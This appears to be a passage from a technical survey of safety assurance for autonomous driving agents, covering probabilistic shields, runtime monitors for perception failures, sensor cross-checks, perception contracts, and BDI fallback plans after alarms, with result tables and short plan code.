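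Some shields avoid stuck states by comparing each action with the safest one available, so that at least one always passes. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that this doesn't bound the total risk, even with perfect perception, because small increases can add up. They also prove that, even then, no shield can enforce a limit on total risk without interfering with some controller that already respects it. Suppose a system is equally likely to reach either of two places, each place offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on total risk is 50%. A controller that takes the fatal action in only one of the places stays within the limit. But a shield that allows both fatal actions also allows a controller that always crashes, so it has to block one of them, and this interferes with a controller that was within the limit.

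### What a stuck vehicle should do

In these simulations a run ends when the filter permits nothing, but a real car keeps moving. Scarbro and colleagues mention taking another image, going straight on, halting or alerting a human operator, and leave the choice outside their work. The choice affects which filter is safest. If a share r of stuck runs end in an accident, the total accident rate is

failed + r × stuck.

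With the figures from the separate comparison, the conformal shield at 99.5% confidence has a lower total than the interval filter when r is below about 0.49. If the emergency action fails more often than that, the extra blocking causes more harm than it prevents. This assumes the emergency action is equally risky for both filters, but a vehicle that gets stuck at speed is in more danger than one that gets stuck at a standstill.

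A BDI agent can take the emergency action in a plan that responds to the failure event. In Vezina and Esfandiari's extension, a programmer could write:

```
-!propose(accelerate) : near_crossing & possible(person_ahead) <- slow_down; look_again.
-!propose(Action)     : true                                   <- brake.
```

The first plan allows time for more reports, which may settle the question if the vehicle's movement gives the camera a better view. The second plan has the context `true`, so uncertainty cannot disable it.

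Even braking fails the original test if there may also be a lorry close behind. Braking is unsafe in one possible state and driving on in another, so a rule that requires safety in every state permits neither. The agent has to compare risks instead. If the probability of a pedestrian is at least 0.3 and the probability of a lorry too close to stop is at most 0.05, braking is the better choice.

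## Checking the assumptions about perception and control at run time

The risk calculations and proofs described so far rest on assumptions that engineers made before the vehicle set off. Software can check some of these assumptions during the journey and warn the agent when one fails.

### A monitor generated from the verification model

Engineers often speed up an AJPF proof by excluding percepts they consider impossible, such as a driver pressing both pedals at once. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) turns these exclusions into a runtime check. The engineer writes a trace expression, which is a formal description of the order in which percepts may appear and disappear and the agent may act. Software then turns this description into both the test program that AJPF uses and a monitor that runs alongside the finished agent. The monitor keeps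 track of which events may come next and logs an error if any other event occurs.

Their example is the cruise-control agent. The property to prove was

□(B safe → □◇(B safe ∨ B braking)),

which means that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always return to believing either that it is safe or that it is braking. As noted earlier, the version that never overrides the driver passed only the restricted test, which assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. The monitor checks that assumption as follows.

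| What the agent currently perceives | Event that triggers an error |
|---|---|
| not safe, driver not accelerating | the driver starts to accelerate |
| safe, driver not accelerating | none |
| safe, driver accelerating | `safe` disappears |

In the last row, the vehicle can leave the cases that AJPF examined even if the driver does nothing new. This happens if the car in front brakes suddenly while the driver's foot is on the accelerator.

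Ferrando and colleagues ran the agent in a motorway simulator and caused a crash by accelerating in unsafe conditions. The monitor logged an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, which showed that the proof no longer applied, but it did not prevent the crash. They also note that an error does not always mean danger, since a driver who presses both pedals may do no harm.

At the crossing, this monitor accepts any false sequence of percepts that could have been true. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the agent may receive `near_crossing` and `~person_ahead`, as it would on an empty road, and the assumptions must allow for empty roads. The monitor can also flag fewer sequences when the proof covers more of them. If AJPF has tried every set of percepts in every order, no sequence of those percepts can trigger an error. Detecting a false percept requires other information, such as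 the network's internal activity, a second sensor or knowledge of how people move.

### Looking for signs that the network is failing

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The operating-conditions monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the planned range. The unfamiliar-input monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the image is), and rejected images with values that were extreme compared with the training images. The model-failure monitor compared the network's internal activity with its activity during correct detections. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images.

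| Monitor | Wrong answers caught, as a share of all images | Right answers rejected, as a share of all images | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| unfamiliar input | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| model failure | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| all three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories and conclude that there are still too many false alarms for safety-critical use.

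They also tested each monitor on corrupted images. With moderate defocus blur, the unfamiliar-input monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. With moderate frosted blur, it caught about one error in six. An image can evidently become hard to interpret while its brightness, saturation, edges and entropy stay within the usual range.

Even a perfect test for unfamiliar images would not flag ordinary scenes in which the network misses a person. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, measured this on everyday photographs in which a standard detector found 64.3% of the people. They set three methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs to reject 5% of the images that the detector had handled correctly. Among the accepted images, the detector still found only about 65% of the people. They then trained a monitor on examples of the detector's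 failures. It compares the detector's internal activity with the output of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and treats a mismatch as a warning. At the same setting, the detector found 84.5% of the people in accepted images. In rain, snow and fog, it found 71.4%, compared with 66.1% without a monitor. The monitor runs a second large network on every image, and Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay.

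In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a monitor to recognise when a LiDAR detector has missed a road user in the corridor ahead. The detector made this error in 15% of their test frames. The monitor examines the detector's internal activity over several frames.

| Share of frames with a missed object that the monitor flags | Share of other frames that it flags wrongly |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
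| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 90% setting, the monitor would raise an alarm in about 68% of all frames, so an agent that braked at every alarm would hardly move. The detector's own confidence was worse than chance at identifying frames with a missed object. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because such frames usually contain many other objects, at least one of which the detector recognises with high confidence.

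### Comparing two sensors

A second sensor can reveal a pedestrian whom the first one misses, even if the first sensor's network shows no sign of an error. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector separately on the same recorded drives and checked which detectors found each object.

| Objects | Both | Camera only | LiDAR only | Neither |
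|---|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrians, all distances | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% |
| all objects within 10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| all objects at 10 to 30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% |

The camera detector missed 57.9% of pedestrians, and LiDAR found about a third of those. Comparing the sensors cannot reveal the 37.1% of pedestrians that both missed. If the sensors had failed independently, both would have missed only 29%, so some pedestrians are hard for both to detect. The figures include distant people and count a detection as a miss if its position is too far off. But a car that needs 19 metres to react and stop from 50 km/h relies on detections in the 10-to-30-metre band, where both detectors missed one object in five.

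When the sensors disagree, the agent must decide which to trust. An agent that brakes if either sensor reports a person will detect more pedestrians, but it will also brake for both sensors' false reports. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests using consistency over time as further evidence when disagreement alone does not identify the unreliable sensor. Many vehicles merge the sensor data before detecting anything, which can hide the disagreement. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, note that merging can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it. They have released 94 routines that add labelled faults to camera, LiDAR and radar recordings, so engineers can test whether a monitor detects the faults.

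The second detector can be a conventional LiDAR algorithm instead of a neural network. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) established strict bounds on what such an algorithm can detect, and *Perception Simplex* (2022) uses verifiable detection of this kind to guard against obstacles that a neural network misses. The algorithm cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a litter bin, but a plan that brakes for anything in the lane does not need the distinction. It is less useful to a plan that must respond to someone on the pavement who is about to step out.

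### Checking that objects move plausibly

A person walking at about 1.5 metres per second moves 7.5 centimetres between frames at 20 frames a second, so someone in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane cannot leave it within one frame. If `person_ahead` disappears from one frame to the next, a monitor can raise an alarm and the agent can keep braking. The label kept changing in Tempe, so such a check would have had many inconsistencies to detect.

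The time for a warning can be short. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle that its detector has started to miss. The tracking software, which remembers earlier detections, drops the vehicle after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. A plausibility check could raise an alarm at the first miss, but like the prediction check described earlier, it overlooks objects that the detector never reports or always mislabels.

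### Perception contracts

Some perception errors are harmless because the controller would do the right thing anyway. A perception contract states which errors are acceptable in each situation. For every true state x, it gives a set M(x) of acceptable estimates, and it has to meet two conditions:

- **Correctness:** if the vehicle is in a set R of safe states, any estimate in M(x) leads to an action that keeps it in R.
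- **Conformance:** the estimates that the network actually produces lie in M(x).

Engineers can prove correctness from the controller's code and a model of the vehicle's motion. They have to check conformance against labelled data.

Suppose the agent starts an emergency stop when the estimated distance to a pedestrian, d̂, is 20 metres or less, and then brakes until the car has stopped. At 50 km/h, with half a second's delay, it must start by 19 metres. The car travels just under 0.7 metres between frames, so at least one frame falls between 19 and 19.7 metres. The contract therefore needs only

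d̂ ≤ 20 whenever 19 ≤ d ≤ 19.7,

where d is the true distance. At 40 metres, an underestimate of 25 metres merely stops the car early. At 19.7 metres, an overestimate of half a metre could delay braking until it is too late. A single error bound for every distance would have to be 0.3 metres, which is far stricter than necessary at 40 metres.

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, built early contracts of this kind for a simulated electric car that stays in its lane using a network called LaneNet. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into up to 160 cells and, for each cell, fitted a simple formula to LaneNet's typical estimates, including any consistent bias. The controller was required never to let the car's deviation from its path increase, so they calculated how far an estimate could stray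 from the formula before the controller would break this requirement. The program checker CBMC confirmed that the controller's code met the requirement for every estimate within these limits.

In several of the smallest cells, more than 90% of LaneNet's estimates were within the limits. The contract failed near the centre of the lane because a perfectly placed car can only get worse, so the requirement allowed almost no error. Hsieh and colleagues consider this less serious, since the car is safest there. A second study, of a farm robot that drives between rows of maize or tobacco, showed the same pattern. The robot hits the plants if it strays more than 22.8 centimetres from the middle.

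They warn that the 90% is not a probability of safety, because they sampled positions and conditions evenly, whereas a real car spends more time in some situations than in others.

Since then, according to Mitra and colleagues, researchers have applied contracts to automated landing and formation flight. Contracts can also help determine the conditions in which a system may operate. Engineers start with a wide range and narrow it until they find a contract that meets both requirements. One study used this method to find lighting levels and sun angles that are safe for automated landing.

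A vehicle cannot check conformance while driving, because it does not know the true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore run the contract backwards. Given an estimate y, they find all the true states that could have produced it,

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)},

and let the controller act on the riskiest. They tested this on simulated cruise control in various weather and road conditions, using 45 scenarios in which the original system had violated a safety requirement. The correction kept the vehicle safe in 33 of them, and corrected journeys took 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 failed because the set of possible states left out the true one. They had trained another neural network to produce these sets, so the method replaces the original perception assumption with an assumption about that network.

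Contracts are best suited to numerical estimates such as distances. If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no distance to correct. A contract for the agent that brakes on `person_ahead` would have to require the detector to report every relevant person, which is close to the original perception assumption.

### Noticing when an action stops working

The system guarantee also assumes that the vehicle stops in time once the agent brakes. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) propose that a BDI agent should keep a description of each of its actions, including its required conditions and expected effects. While an action runs, the agent compares the expected effects with what it perceives. An action starts as "functional", becomes "suspect" when it fails, and "deprecated" after repeated failures. The agent then looks for another action with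 the same effect, or learns a new description of what the deprecated action now does. A planner repairs the affected plans, and AJPF can verify them again.

In the article's example, a Mars rover finds that a familiar route is blocked. If it can still reach its destination by going round, it updates the journey's expected time and energy use. The article outlines a research programme and reports no experiments.

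For the crossing, the expected effect of `brake` might be that the car slows by at least 10 km/h in the first half-second. Hard braking on a dry road slows it by about 14 km/h in that time. On ice, the car might slow by only 3 km/h, and it would travel nearly 7 metres before the agent learned that its control assumption was false. The agent could then try to steer away, but it would have no chance to learn from repeated failures. Stringer and colleagues recommend a controlled stop where learning from failure would be unsafe, but here that would depend on braking, the action that has just failed.

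They also assume that every report the agent receives is correct. If the wheels lock and the speed sensor reads zero, the braking action appears to have succeeded. An accelerometer, which measures the change in speed without relying on the wheels, would expose this error.

Action descriptions are especially useful when developers retrain a learned controller. The AJPF proof still holds if the agent's plans and possible percepts stay the same, because it never covered the controller, but the control assumption may now be false. Suppose a plan lets a learned skill creep towards the crossing, assuming that it drives at 5 km/h and can stop within a metre. If the retrained skill drives at 12 km/h, it needs about 2.4 metres to stop, including the distance travelled during a half-second delay, so the same choice by the agent is no longer safe.

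Developers can test the new skill against the old description before release. If it meets the description, the plans that rely on it can stay as they are. If not, someone has to change the plans and verify them again. Retraining a skill or adding a filter can also make the measured perception error rates out of date, because the vehicle may follow a different path.

### What to do after an alarm

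Ferrando and colleagues suggest that, after an alarm, the system could hand control to a human or a failsafe system, or reason about whether it is still safe. A human may not be able to take over the car in time, so the agent must have its own plan. That plan also relies on beliefs, some of which may come from the sensor that triggered the alarm.

Suppose a monitor reports that the camera is unreliable as the car approaches the crossing at 50 km/h.

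| Situation | Suitable response | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| 30 metres away, nothing close behind | brake hard, stopping after 19 metres | rear radar |
| 30 metres away, lorry close behind | slow gently | rear radar |
| on tram tracks just before the crossing | clear the tracks, then stop | map and position sensor |
| already stopped at the crossing | stay stopped | wheel sensors |

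None of these responses has to rely on the camera. The first three could become the following plans, listed in order of priority:

```
+camera_alarm : on_tracks     <- clear_tracks; brake.
+camera_alarm : ~close_behind <- brake.
+camera_alarm : true          <- slow_gently.
```

The second plan requires an explicit report that nothing is close behind, so a missing radar report leads to gentle braking. Clearing the tracks means moving while the camera is unreliable, so `clear_tracks` should use LiDAR to check for obstacles in front.

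Gentle braking can start too late to stop the car before the crossing. At 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 48 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so if the alarm comes 30 metres before the crossing, the car reaches it at about 31 km/h. From 30 km/h, it would have stopped within 18 metres. Slowing down at an early, uncertain warning therefore makes it easier for the agent to stop in time later. It also makes false alarms less disruptive than if every alarm caused an emergency stop.

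AJPF can verify these plans if the engineer adds `camera_alarm` to the list of percepts. Default negation is as risky here as it was with `person_ahead`, since `not camera_alarm` also succeeds when the monitor has crashed. The design is safer if the monitor sends `camera_ok` with every frame and the agent lets the controller accelerate only while those reports keep arriving.
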